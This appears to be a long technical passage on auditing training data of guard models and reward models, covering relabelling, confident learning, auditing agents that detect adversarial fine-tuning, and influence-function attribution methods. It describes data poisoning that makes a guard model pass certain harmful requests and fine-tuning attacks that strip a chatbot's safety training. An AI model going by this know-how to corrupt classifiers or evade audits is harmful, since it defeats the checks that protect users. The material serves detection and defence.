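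The team changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in their sample from BeaverTails and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in their sample from ToxicChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. (The paper also gives the BeaverTails sample as 180 items, but 14.67% of 180 is not a whole number.) The team balanced the samples across categories, so neither figure estimates the error rate of the full data set. Even if the 150 BeaverTails items had been a simple random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 21%.

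Many of the changed labels had not been mistakes. Some ToxicChat items contained no chatbot answer. The original annotators had judged the user's message, while Suleymanov and colleagues judged the answer and counted an empty one as safe. Other original labels look like real errors, such as a BeaverTails label of "unsafe" on a short description of foxglove, a garden plant, that said it is toxic in large amounts. A few of the corrections are doubtful. One item asked how to find garages that break up stolen cars, and the answer suggested contacting the police and the vehicle registration office. The audit changed the answer's label from "safe" to "unsafe".

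The method can also miss errors, because nobody reviewed the labels that matched CourtGuard's output. For the same reason, the corrections were bound to favour CourtGuard. Its accuracy on 1,785 test items rose from 85.5% to 90.7% with the corrected labels, while WildGuard's rose from 84.0% to 87.9%. A developer who corrects test labels this way should therefore have people review some of the matching labels too.

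The rates in these studies measure disagreement with a particular policy, and only some of that disagreement is error. To find errors in a guard model's training data, the relabelling models and reviewers need the policy the original labellers were supposed to follow. Otherwise the auditor will spend most of their time on examples like the bomb requests in Anthropic's chemical-weapons data, which were rightly labelled "harmless".

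### How honest mistakes hide deliberate ones

Suppose relabelling identifies every wrong label without error. A human check of preference labels, discussed later, found that about 13% were wrong. At that rate, the running example would contain about 4,290 honest mistakes besides the 32 corrupted examples, so only about one in 135 wrong labels would belong to the group that causes the failure. A reviewer who read 500 random examples would find about 65 wrong labels and, more likely than not, none of the 32.

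This matters less if the developer corrects every wrong label, because that also corrects the 32. But developers may decide to tolerate a 13% error rate. That would often be the right decision if the mistakes were scattered, but here it would leave the 32 in place.

Sorting the wrong labels by subject can help separate sabotage from honest mistakes. If the data set covers 100 kinds of request in equal numbers, each kind has about 43 honest mistakes, and chance alone would rarely push one above 60. The kind with the 32 corrupted examples would have about 75. Honest mistakes can cluster too, so a high count is a reason to read that group, but it doesn't prove sabotage. Sorting by annotator is less effective. Each of 22 annotators would make about 195 honest mistakes, and an extra 32 would raise one person's total to 227, which a less careful worker could easily reach.

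### Confident learning

Before language models could judge texts well, auditors needed a way to find wrong labels using only the data set itself. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang introduced in 2019, is the best-known method. It works in three steps:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and have it predict the labels of the fifth, then repeat until every example has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.
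2. For each label, average the predicted probability of that label over all the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag an example if the predicted probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold.

If a classifier gives examples labelled "harmful" an average 0.85 probability of being harmful, the threshold for "harmful" is 0.85. An example labelled "harmless" with a 0.93 probability of being harmful is suspect, while one at 0.60 is not. Using the average instead of a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 allows for classifiers that are generally too sure or too unsure about one of the labels.

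Confident learning works well for scattered honest mistakes, because the classifier learns the right answer from the correctly labelled examples around each wrong one, but it works much less well for groups of similar corrupted examples. When the classifier predicts labels for one fifth of the running example's data, it has trained on the other four fifths, which contain about 26 of the 32 corrupted examples. In the ridge example from the previous section, with λ at 10, 26 corrupted examples give harmful requests of that kind a score of (10 − 26)/(10 + 26), or −0.44. The classifier would therefore predict that the held-out corrupted examples are harmless, which matches their wrong labels, so confident learning would not flag them.

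The method is still available in the open-source library Cleanlab, and using it to decide which labels people should read first takes little effort. Language models have an advantage in finding wrong labels directly, because they draw on knowledge from outside the data set and have not learned from the corrupted examples. The data-audit tool in *Safactory*, for instance, uses a language model to check whether the two answers in a preference pair have been swapped.

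### Full review by AI models and agents

That tool performs a full review, in which software checks every training example for many kinds of problem at once. It has 23 checkers for 13 types of risk, including swapped labels, backdoors, leaked personal data and text written to give instructions to a model. Some checkers match fixed patterns such as bank card numbers, and others use language models or trained classifiers. The backdoor checker looks for patterns across the whole data set, while the rest judge one example at a time.

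Two of the trained classifiers, Llama Guard and WildGuard, are guard models. They are reasonable for checking a chatbot's training data but less suitable for checking another guard model's. If the new guard model and WildGuard learned from the same faulty public data, WildGuard may miss the examples the auditor wants to find. The tool also combines its findings into one weighted safety score, which 32 bad examples among 33,000 might barely change, so auditors should read the individual findings.

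Having a model review every example can save people a lot of reading, even if the model is imperfect. Suppose it flags all 32 corrupted examples and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. If the data set has no other errors, people would have to read 362 examples to find all 32. If 13% of the labels are honest mistakes, a good reviewer would flag those too, leaving people about 4,600 examples to read.

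An AI agent can go further than a checker because it can form a suspicion while reading the data and then test it on the trained model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built such an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their chatbots. A customer could use fine-tuning to remove a chatbot's safety training, even with data in which each example looks harmless on its own. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, received the customer's data and the model before and after fine-tuning. It could read individual examples, request a summary of the whole data set, question both models, run a standard test of 330 harmful prompts, adapt that test to what it had noticed in the data, and run Python code. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

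The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each job 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools, and a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of the audits of harmless jobs, the agent detected the attack in 90 of the 160 audits of harmful jobs (56.2%). It detected each of the eight attacks at least once.

| Tools given to the agent | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
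|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summary of all data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent did badly when it could only question the models, because many of the attacks were visible only in responses to particular prompts, and the clues to those prompts were in the training data. That is a good reason to give an auditor that data as well as the finished classifier.

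The figures at 1% are fragile because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools. A 1% rate therefore means a single false alarm, and one or two unusually high scores can force the threshold up. This probably explains why detection fell from 47.7% to 4.2% when the agent gained a tool, then rose to 56.2% when it gained another. At 5%, the last three sets of tools perform almost equally. The headline figure also comes from the best of nine sets of tools, with the threshold chosen on the same audits, so performance on new attacks might be lower.

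Some of the false alarms had a basis. One harmless job taught the model Kashmiri, and afterwards it sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. Another used Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions that damaged guard models in Hossain and colleagues' experiments. A third, about proteins and disease, received high scores because the agent mistook the data for false medical information.

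Repeating the audit increased detection. In one arrangement, ten agents with access to the data and both models audited a job separately, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. This detected 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of that kind took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Detection also varied by model. With those tools, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% at the 1% threshold, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Today's best models are far more capable than either, so a repeat of the study would probably detect more, although attackers also have access to better models.

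The closest test to the running example was a job with 1,000 training examples, of which 1% were harmful in combination. An agent that reads one example at a time and stops after a few dozen steps is likely to miss those ten examples, just as a small random sample is. The summary tool addressed this by having a cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the data in blocks of 100 examples and copy out any suspicious ones in full. The agent then tested those on the fine-tuned model. The running example would need 330 blocks for its 33,000 examples, and its share of bad examples is a tenth as large.

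Egler and colleagues scored whole jobs rather than individual examples, and they tested chatbots rather than guard models. A guard model returns a verdict instead of an answer, so an agent would have to look for requests on which the verdict had changed. If the model was an ordinary chatbot before fine-tuning, that earlier model may be no use for the comparison. The agent would need the previous version of the classifier instead, which is another reason to keep old versions.

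### Examples that pass every check

Random review and relabelling both check whether labels are correct, so neither can find correctly labelled examples that teach a model a misleading pattern. This can happen by accident. If most of the harmless chemistry questions in a data set came from one school's worksheets and began with the same heading, a guard model might learn to treat the heading as a sign of harmlessness. Every label would be correct, so relabelling by three models and a panel of experts would find no errors.

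Auditing agents can in principle notice such a pattern, but Egler and colleagues expect them to miss backdoors that rely on correctly labelled examples. Their agent had the lowest detection rate on an attack whose training data was only numbers, written by a model with harmful tendencies. When the agent did detect this attack, it was often because it mistook the wording of the prompts for a jailbreak.

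Clarke and colleagues found that some batches of data have an effect only in combination with clean data, so checking each delivery separately can also miss corruption. The developer has to test a classifier trained on the combined data and, if it fails, trace the failure to the examples responsible.

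## How data attribution scores each training example

Suppose the developer in the running example has found ten harmful requests of one kind that the guard model lets through. Data attribution gives each of the 33,000 training examples a score that estimates how much it contributed to that failure, so an auditor can read the highest-scoring examples first. A correctly labelled example can also get a high score, because the score depends only on the example's effect on the model.

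Most attribution methods start from the question of what the classifier would do with those ten requests if this one example had been absent from its training data.

### Why nobody retrains once per example

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on the classifier is to delete the example, train again and repeat the test. Doing this for each of 33,000 examples would take 33,000 training runs. At an hour per run on one machine, that is almost four years.

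Even with more machines, random variation between training runs can make the effect of deleting one example hard to measure. Two runs on identical data usually produce slightly different classifiers because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. This variation can easily exceed the effect of a single example, so the auditor would have to average several runs for each deletion or fix all the randomness in advance.

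Deleting one example at a time also works badly when the data contain near-copies. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu et al., 2020) points out that deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together have a large effect. In the ridge example with λ at 10, the harmful request scores −0.52 with all 32 corrupted examples in the data. Removing one of them raises the score to −0.51, and the request still gets through, while removing all 32 raises it to 1. Scores for single examples are therefore better for ranking suspect examples than for predicting whether a deletion will repair the classifier.

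### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a method from statistics into machine learning. The method calculates how a model would change if a training example counted very slightly more or less, without deleting the example or retraining the model.

Write θ for the classifier's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on an example z. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over all n examples as small as possible. The derivation has four steps:

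1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter.
2. Give one example z a small extra weight ε. This adds εL(z, θ) to the average loss, so the gradient at the old parameters is now εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z.
3. The parameters have to move by some small amount δ to bring the gradient back to zero. The Hessian, H, is a square table of curvatures that shows how much each slope changes when each parameter moves. A move of δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, so Hδ + εg = 0, which gives δ = −εH⁻¹g.
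4. Let f measure the failure, for example as the loss on a missed request with its correct label, "harmful". If v is the gradient of f, the move changes f by vᵀδ, which means multiplying the matching entries of v and δ and adding up the results.

Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

influence(z) = −vᵀH⁻¹g

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in f is then (1/n)vᵀH⁻¹g.

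The gradient g describes how the example pulls on the parameters, and v describes which parameter changes make the failure worse. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, describes how far the parameters move in response to a pull. If many other examples constrain a parameter, the curvature is high and a pull moves it only a little. Few examples constrain the parameter for a rare feature, so the same pull moves it much further.

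Koh and Liang used a simple model that told handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the curvature matters. When they left out H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular test image of a 7. When they included it, many of those images proved harmful.

The meaning of the score's sign varies between papers. In the formula above, a positive score means extra weight on the example would raise the loss on the missed request, so the suspects have the highest scores. Garima and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a positive score means the example lowered the loss. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction. If that prediction is the mistake under investigation, the suspects again have the highest scores.

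An auditor who gets the sign wrong will read the examples that did most to prevent the failure. The auditor can check the sign by scoring a training example against itself. Extra weight on an example should lower the loss on that example, so a negative score means the software follows Koh and Liang's convention.

### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for ten examples, nine labeled 1 and one labeled 0. If the loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)², the average loss is smallest when θ is the mean label, 0.9.

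Suppose the 0 is a mistake and we want to know how it affects the prediction. Here f is θ itself, so v is 1. The gradient of the loss on one label is θ − y, which is 0.9 for the 0 and −0.1 for each 1. H is 1, because the slope of the average loss rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The influence of the 0 is therefore −(1 × 1 × 0.9) = −0.9, and the predicted effect of removing it is 0.9/10 = 0.09.

The true effect of removing the 0 is to raise the mean by 0.1, from 0.9 to 1. The 0's score is negative because f is the prediction, not a loss, and extra weight on the 0 would lower the prediction. The formula predicts that removing any one of the 1s would lower the mean by 0.01, and the true figure is 0.011. The 0's score is therefore nine times as large in magnitude as any other label's.

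The small error arises because the formula leaves the curvature unchanged, as if there were still ten labels after one is removed. In this example, the prediction is (n − 1)/n of the true value, where n is the number of labels, so with 33,000 labels the error would be negligible.

The error becomes serious when an auditor adds up the attribution scores of many similar examples. In the ridge example, the formula predicts that removing one of the 32 corrupted examples will raise the score by 0.0113, and the true rise is 0.0116. Multiplying the prediction by 32 gives 0.36, but removing all 32 actually raises the score by 1.52. The corrupted examples supply most of the curvature for the rare feature, so each removal increases the effect of the next. The formula still gives all 32 the same attribution score, so the error does not affect their order.

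### From the formula to a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and that developers usually stop training early. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or have negative curvature in some directions.

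The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and to add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The formula becomes

−vᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix. The extra λ, called damping, ensures that an inverse exists.

According to Grosse and colleagues, the formula now approximates the effect of training the finished model a little on the extra example, with a penalty for changing its parameters or its other outputs. It is less informative about the result of a full training run without the example. For instance, it could miss the effect of an early batch of corrupted examples that changed the course of the classifier's training.

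The Hessian is also too large to store. For a guard model with 8 billion parameters, it has 64 billion billion entries. But the auditor needs only the product vᵀH⁻¹, which the software computes once for each failure and then multiplies by the gradient of each training example. That still leaves 33,000 gradients, each with as many entries as there are trained parameters. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they handle the curvature and the gradients.

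### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The method that needs the least computation ignores the curvature. If one training step on example z moves the parameters by −ηg, where η is the step size, the loss on the missed request changes by about −η(v·g). When the gradients v and g point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step lowers the loss. A corrupted example tends to produce a negative dot product, so the step raises the loss.

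TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up these changes over a training run. In its ideal form, the scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the fall in the loss on the request between the start and the end of training. That would require the parameters at every step, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints:

TracIn(z, request) = Σ ηᵢ(vᵢ·gᵢ)

with one term for each checkpoint i. TracIn needs no Hessian, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, relying on selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were the most informative. By the end of training the gradients are small, so a developer who keeps only the final model loses much of what TracIn could use.

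Simpler versions compare the gradients only once, on the finished model. They use either the dot product or the cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate. LESS, a related method, chooses training data by its similarity to a small target set.

These methods are still used. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ranked 939,343 examples by gradient similarity. They argue that the curvature is unnecessary if the scores are used only to decide which examples to remove. Koh and Liang's experiment is a reason for caution, because leaving out the curvature changed which images appeared harmful, not just how harmful they appeared. A developer who leaves out the curvature could plant some known bad examples and check that they still rank near the top.

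### Approximating the curvature

Koh and Liang estimated the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient by repeated approximation, which can take thousands of steps on a large model. Grosse and colleagues replaced this with EK-FAC, a faster approximation, and applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

EK-FAC treats each layer separately and ignores the curvature between layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature with two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 34 million in total. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the main directions of the small matrices, which corrects part of the error. Finally, it adds the damping.

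The software can keep these matrices for later failures, but Grosse and colleagues recomputed the training gradients for each batch of failures. They also limited the scoring to the parameters of one type of layer. The method is still a standard choice. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) runs it with the public package kronfluence and also runs TRAK and TracIn.

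*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) takes a different shortcut. The Gauss–Newton curvature is an average over training examples, and inverting that average takes a lot of computation. DataInf inverts each example's contribution, for which there is a simple formula, and averages the results. This does not give the same answer as inverting the average. If two examples had curvatures of 1 and 3, the inverse of the average would be 0.5 and the average of the inverses would be 0.67.

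Kwon and colleagues prove that DataInf's possible error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. The method therefore suits classifiers fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

### Compressing the gradients

Even with LoRA, the gradients take up a lot of space. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied DataInf to a reward model in which each training pair had a gradient of 42 million numbers, or 160 megabytes. At that size, the 33,000 gradients in the running example would take up 5.3 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes by shuffling it, applying a random projection and adding up the numbers in equal-sized groups. All 33,000 would then take up about 8.4 gigabytes.

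This kind of compression works because attribution needs only the dot products between gradients. A random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. The dot product of two short lists equals that of the original gradients on average, but any single result contains some random error. Shorter lists save more space but make the error larger.

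TRAK (2023) combines random projections with a linear approximation of the network, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. It usually averages results over several trained models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, for example, trains these models on random halves of the data.

LoGra, from 2024, does the projection with less compute. The gradient for one layer forms a grid, with a row for each output and a column for each input, and LoGra reduces the number of rows and columns separately. If it shrinks the grid to 32 by 32, it stores 1,024 numbers per layer for each example.

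*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) approximates that grid by multiplying a column of 32 numbers by a row of 32, so it stores only 64 numbers. It also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature. Both steps lose information, but they save enough space to use a larger grid. For the same storage, a large grid stored approximately gave better results than a small one stored in more detail. The team used LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million training examples.

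Reddy and colleagues simplified LoRIF further for their ranking by dropping the curvature term and computing gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. They call this version SimpleLoRIF. In their tests, two blocks did noticeably worse than four, and six or eight did little better. They chose four based on a mathematics benchmark, so a developer auditing a guard model would have reason to test that choice again.

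### Retraining on subsets

Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, rely on real training runs. The auditor trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data, records each one's output on the missed request, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. An example's coefficient is roughly the average output with it minus the average without it.

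Training on random halves of the data shows the effect of near-copies more clearly than deleting one example at a time from the full set. In the ridge example, a random half would contain about 16 of the 32 corrupted examples. Removing one of 16 raises the score by 0.031, while removing one of 32 raises it by 0.012.

The method requires so many training runs that it is practical only for small models or small data sets. In larger work, researchers use retraining mainly to evaluate attribution methods. They retrain a model on random subsets of the data and calculate how well an attribution method predicted the order of the results. This measure is called the linear datamodeling score.

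### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function without approximating the curvature. It treats the training run as one calculation that starts with the weights of the examples and ends with the measure of failure, f. It then differentiates this calculation to get the slope of f with respect to each example's weight.

The software starts from the gradient of f on the finished model and goes back through the training run one step at a time. At each step, it computes how each example in the batch affected the parameters and, through them, the final failure. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all the steps. Storing the model after every step would take too much space, so the software saves some states and recomputes the rest.

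MAGIC also suits an audit because it estimates how the particular classifier being audited would have turned out without the example, whereas most other methods estimate how a newly trained classifier would behave on average. MAGIC fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the auditor needs exact records of both. Its estimate is still a linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the auditor removes more data.

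Training also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples lead to proportionate changes in the result. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training are usually enough to achieve this. But MAGIC doesn't measure the influence of those steps, so a corrupted example that appeared only in them would get no score.

Each run of MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that one run can score the training data against any weighted sum of failures, so an auditor with ten missed requests can score the data against all ten combined in a single run. Separate scores for each request would take ten runs, and the paper proposes two ways to estimate them from fewer. Outside safety, *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to choose training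 data for robots.

### Comparing internal representations

RepT, the method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), describes each example by two lists of numbers from one layer of the model and uses no gradients with respect to the parameters. The first list is the model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the answer, which shows how the representation would have to change to make that answer more likely. RepT combines the two lists for each example, and a training example's score is the cosine similarity between its combined list and that of the failure.

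To choose the layer, the researchers run a small set of examples through the model and look for the point where the representations change most from one layer to the next. If no layer stands out, they use the last one. A similar calculation for each token can show which words in a suspect example matter most.

If a guard model writes its verdict as a word, the first token of its answer would be all or part of the verdict, so RepT should score highly those similar requests that push the verdict in the same direction. But RepT measures similarity and does not estimate how the model would behave if it had been trained without the example. A sound example that resembles the failure could therefore get a high score without having caused it.

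| Method | What it computes | What it leaves out | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Dot products of gradients, added up over checkpoints | Curvature and most training steps | Checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with simplified curvature | Curvature between layers | Small matrices for each layer |
| DataInf | Influence function with an average of simple inverses | Exact inverse of the average curvature | One gradient per example |
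| TRAK | Influence function on shortened gradients | Detail lost in projection | Short gradients from several models |
| LoGra | The same, with a separate projection for each layer | Detail lost in projection, curvature between layers | A small grid per layer and example |
| LoRIF | The same, with simplified grids | Finer detail of gradients and curvature | A row and a column per layer and example |
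| Datamodels | Linear prediction from retrained models | Interactions between examples | Results of many training runs |
| MAGIC | Exact influence function for one training run | Effects that are not proportional to weight | Some states of the run and the order of the data |
| RepT | Similarity of representations and their gradients | Effect of removing an example | Representations and gradients from one layer |

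Most of these methods have public software. *Traceprop* (2026) lists several packages, including kronfluence, DataInf and LESS, and notes that none of them connects to records of where the data came from. A developer would have to match the highest-scoring examples to their annotators and suppliers separately.

### Choosing the reference set

With any attribution method, the auditor has to decide which behaviour to trace. The software scores the training data against a reference set, which is a small set of known failures or trusted examples. If the set contains several examples, the auditor usually averages their gradients and uses the average as v.

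Known failures are the natural choice for the reference set when someone has reported a problem. In the running example, only ten of the 110 failures in the developer's test of 2,000 harmful requests come from the corrupted examples. If the auditor averaged all 110, those ten would make up 9% of the reference set, and the top of the ranking would mostly reflect other problems. Sorting the failures by subject and scoring each group separately is better.

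Trusted examples are examples whose labels the auditor has good reason to believe, whether or not the classifier gets them right. Scoring against them shows which training examples make the classifier worse in general. This can find scattered label errors, but it can easily miss a small hidden group of them. If the auditor used all 2,000 harmful test requests as trusted examples, the kind of request that the corruption affects would make up only 0.5% of the set.

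Trusted examples work better if the auditor picks them with a suspected fault in mind. To find labels that favoured long answers, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also short. To find labels that favoured flattery, they used 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful and objective. A training pair that raises the loss on such a set probably teaches the fault.

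An auditor can also combine failures with trusted examples. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier method, by He and colleagues (2024), that compares each training example with harmful answers and with refusals of the same requests. Its score is

g·g(harmful) − g·g(safe)

where the last two gradients are averages over the harmful answers and the refusals. Because the requests are the same, the subtraction removes much of what the two sets share, such as the topic. For a guard model, the auditor could pair each missed request with a similar one that the model handles correctly. That should give less weight to training examples that merely concern the same subject.

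The reference examples also need labels. For a harmful request that the classifier missed, the auditor can use the correct label, "harmful", and look for training examples that raise the loss, or use the classifier's wrong verdict, "harmless", and look for training examples that lower the loss. For a single failure, both labels give the same ranking if the auditor reads the sign correctly.

The choice of label matters when gradients are averaged over several missed requests. If the model is 95% sure that a missed request is harmless, the gradient with the correct label is 19 times as large as the gradient with the wrong one (0.95 against 0.05). If the model is only 60% sure, the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Using the correct label therefore gives the most weight to confident failures, whereas using the wrong verdict gives the most weight to borderline ones. An auditor looking for corrupted data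 will usually care more about the confident failures.

It is safest to take the failures from the classifier under investigation. Reddy and colleagues did this when tracing harmful answers, and found that gradients computed on one model did not always carry over to another model's answers. Auditors should also check the reference labels by hand, because a wrong label reverses that example's contribution to the average.

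### Preference pairs

For a reward model, write d for the gradient of r(chosen) minus the gradient of r(rejected), and p for the probability that the model gives to the label in the data. The gradient of the preference loss is then

g = −(1 − p)d

Anything that affects both scores equally cancels out in d, so the comparison depends on what distinguishes the two answers. Min and colleagues use the same influence function as before, with this gradient for the training pair and the gradients of the reference pairs in v. If there is one reference pair, the influence of a training pair is

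−(1 − p(reference))(1 − p(training)) × d(reference)ᵀH⁻¹d(training)

For example, a training pair and a reference pair might be nearly identical, with the last part of the formula equal to 1 when both labels are correct. If the model gives the better answer a 73% probability in each pair, the influence is −0.27 × 0.27, or −0.07. The negative sign means the training pair lowers the loss on the reference pair. If someone has swapped the training label, d changes sign and the model gives the label in the data a probability of only 27%, so the influence is 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.20. The swapped pair therefore raises the loss on the reference pair, and by more than the correctly labeled pair lowers it.

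The score applies to the pair as a whole and doesn't show which answer caused the problem. A person still has to read both.

### Corrupted examples that the classifier has learned

The factor 1 − p can lower the scores of the examples an auditor most wants to find. Suppose a guard model has learned the running example's corrupted labels so well that it gives each a 99% probability. Then 1 − p is 0.01 for each corrupted example. For a correctly labeled but ambiguous example whose label gets a 60% probability, it is 40 times as large, at 0.4. All else being equal, the correctly labeled example would get the larger score.

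TracIn can partly avoid this shrinking of gradients by using checkpoints from before the model learned the corrupted labels. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs only the finished model. It replaces the usual loss, −log p, with −log(p/(1 − p)) when computing the gradients. The new gradient points in the same direction but lacks the factor 1 − p, so confidence no longer shrinks it. In the paper's tests on language models, the change made several methods better at finding the documents from which a model had learned a fact.

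For classifiers with two possible labels, the same answer follows from asking what would happen if the auditor corrected the label instead of removing the example. Koh and Liang's formula for a changed example uses the gradient with the new label minus the gradient with the old one. For a preference pair, the old gradient is −(1 − p)d. Swapping the label reverses d and replaces p with 1 − p, so the new gradient is pd. The difference is

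pd + (1 − p)d = d

and p has dropped out. The same holds for a guard model that chooses between "harmful" and "harmless". An auditor who ranks examples by the predicted effect of correcting their labels therefore does not lose the corrupted ones just because the classifier has learned them well.

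## What attribution has found in reward and safety data

Researchers usually test an attribution method by planting bad examples in a data set, training a model on it and checking how high the method ranks those examples. Min and colleagues did this with a reward model, and their study is the closest to an audit of a safety classifier. Most of the other tests trace chatbots' unsafe behaviour to their training data, so they are evidence about the attribution methods but not audits of classifiers.

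### Two planted faults in a reward model

Min and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. In the first, they imitated labellers who prefer long answers by marking the longer answer as preferred in a fifth of the pairs. Some of those labels already favoured the longer answer, so this flipped 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total.

In the second experiment, the researchers imitated labellers who like flattery. They had GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rate how sycophantic each answer was, then flipped the label on pairs where the preferred answer was slightly less sycophantic than the other. This changed about 626 labels, or 4.17% of the total. The ratings were rough, with a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings on a sample of 100 answers, though two human raters agreed with each other only a little better, at 0.62.

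The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each altered data set. They then used the influence function to score every training pair against a reference set of other pairs. For the first fault, the preferred answers in the reference set were short, and for the second, they were objective.

The main measure of success was AUC, the chance that a random flipped pair scores higher than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The influence scores reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Four simpler methods, based on the reward model's confidence or on distances between its internal activations, scored at most 0.616 for length and 0.585 for flattery. Compressing the gradients did little harm, since the method scored 0.794 and 0.715 without compression.

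The length result is less impressive than it looks, because a program could catch every flipped label by flagging all pairs that favour the longer answer. In the validation data, 57% of pairs do. If the training data were similar before the flips, this program would have an AUC of about 0.69 without using the reward model. Min and colleagues did not include such a program among their comparisons. Flattery is harder to measure by counting, so the flattery experiment is the better test of what attribution adds.

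### Why a good AUC can still mean a bad list

AUC averages over the whole ranking, but an auditor reads only the top of it. Suppose one method puts 16 of the running example's 32 corrupted examples in the first 16 places and scatters the other 16 at random, while a second method spreads all 32 evenly over the top half of the ranking. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but an auditor finds 16 corrupted examples by reading 16 with the first method and has to read about 500 examples to find each corrupted one with the second.

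AUC also takes no account of how rare the bad examples are. Precision, the share of flagged examples that are truly bad, depends heavily on it. If π is the share of bad examples in the data, t the share of them that the method catches (its recall) and f its false-positive rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Take a method that catches half of the bad examples and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

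| | Length experiment | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 15,000 | 33,000 |
| Bad examples | 984 | 32 |
| Bad examples flagged | 492 | 16 |
| Sound examples flagged | 701 | 1,648 |
| Precision | 41% | 1% |

The method has the same recall and false-positive rate in both columns, and only the share of bad examples differs. To reach 41% precision in the running example, the method could wrongly flag no more than about 23 of the 32,968 sound examples, a false-positive rate of 0.07%.

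A list with 1% precision can still save a lot of work. An auditor reading the 1,664 flagged examples in random order would need to read about 285 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one corrupted example. With a random sample of the full data set, the auditor would need to read about 2,950. If the records are good, the auditor may be able to use one corrupted example to find the rest.

The list gets better if a language model also checks the flagged labels. With the 4,290 honest mistakes assumed earlier, only one in 135 wrong labels belongs to the group that causes the failure. Suppose the language model identifies every wrong label, and attribution flags 5% of the honest mistakes, as it does with correctly labelled examples. The overlap would then be about 231 examples, and 16 of those, or one in 14, would belong to the group. Real honest mistakes may get higher attribution scores than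 correctly labelled examples, which would reduce the gain.

Min and colleagues also report average precision, which is the mean of the precision values calculated at each bad example in the ranking. A random order scores about the share of bad examples, here 0.066 for length and 0.042 for flattery. The influence scores reached 0.237 and 0.121, about three to four times as good as chance but far below a perfect score of 1. To catch 80% of the flipped labels, an auditor would have to read about 5,500 pairs (37% of the data) for length and about 7,850 pairs (just over half) for flattery.

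### Attribution against language-model judges

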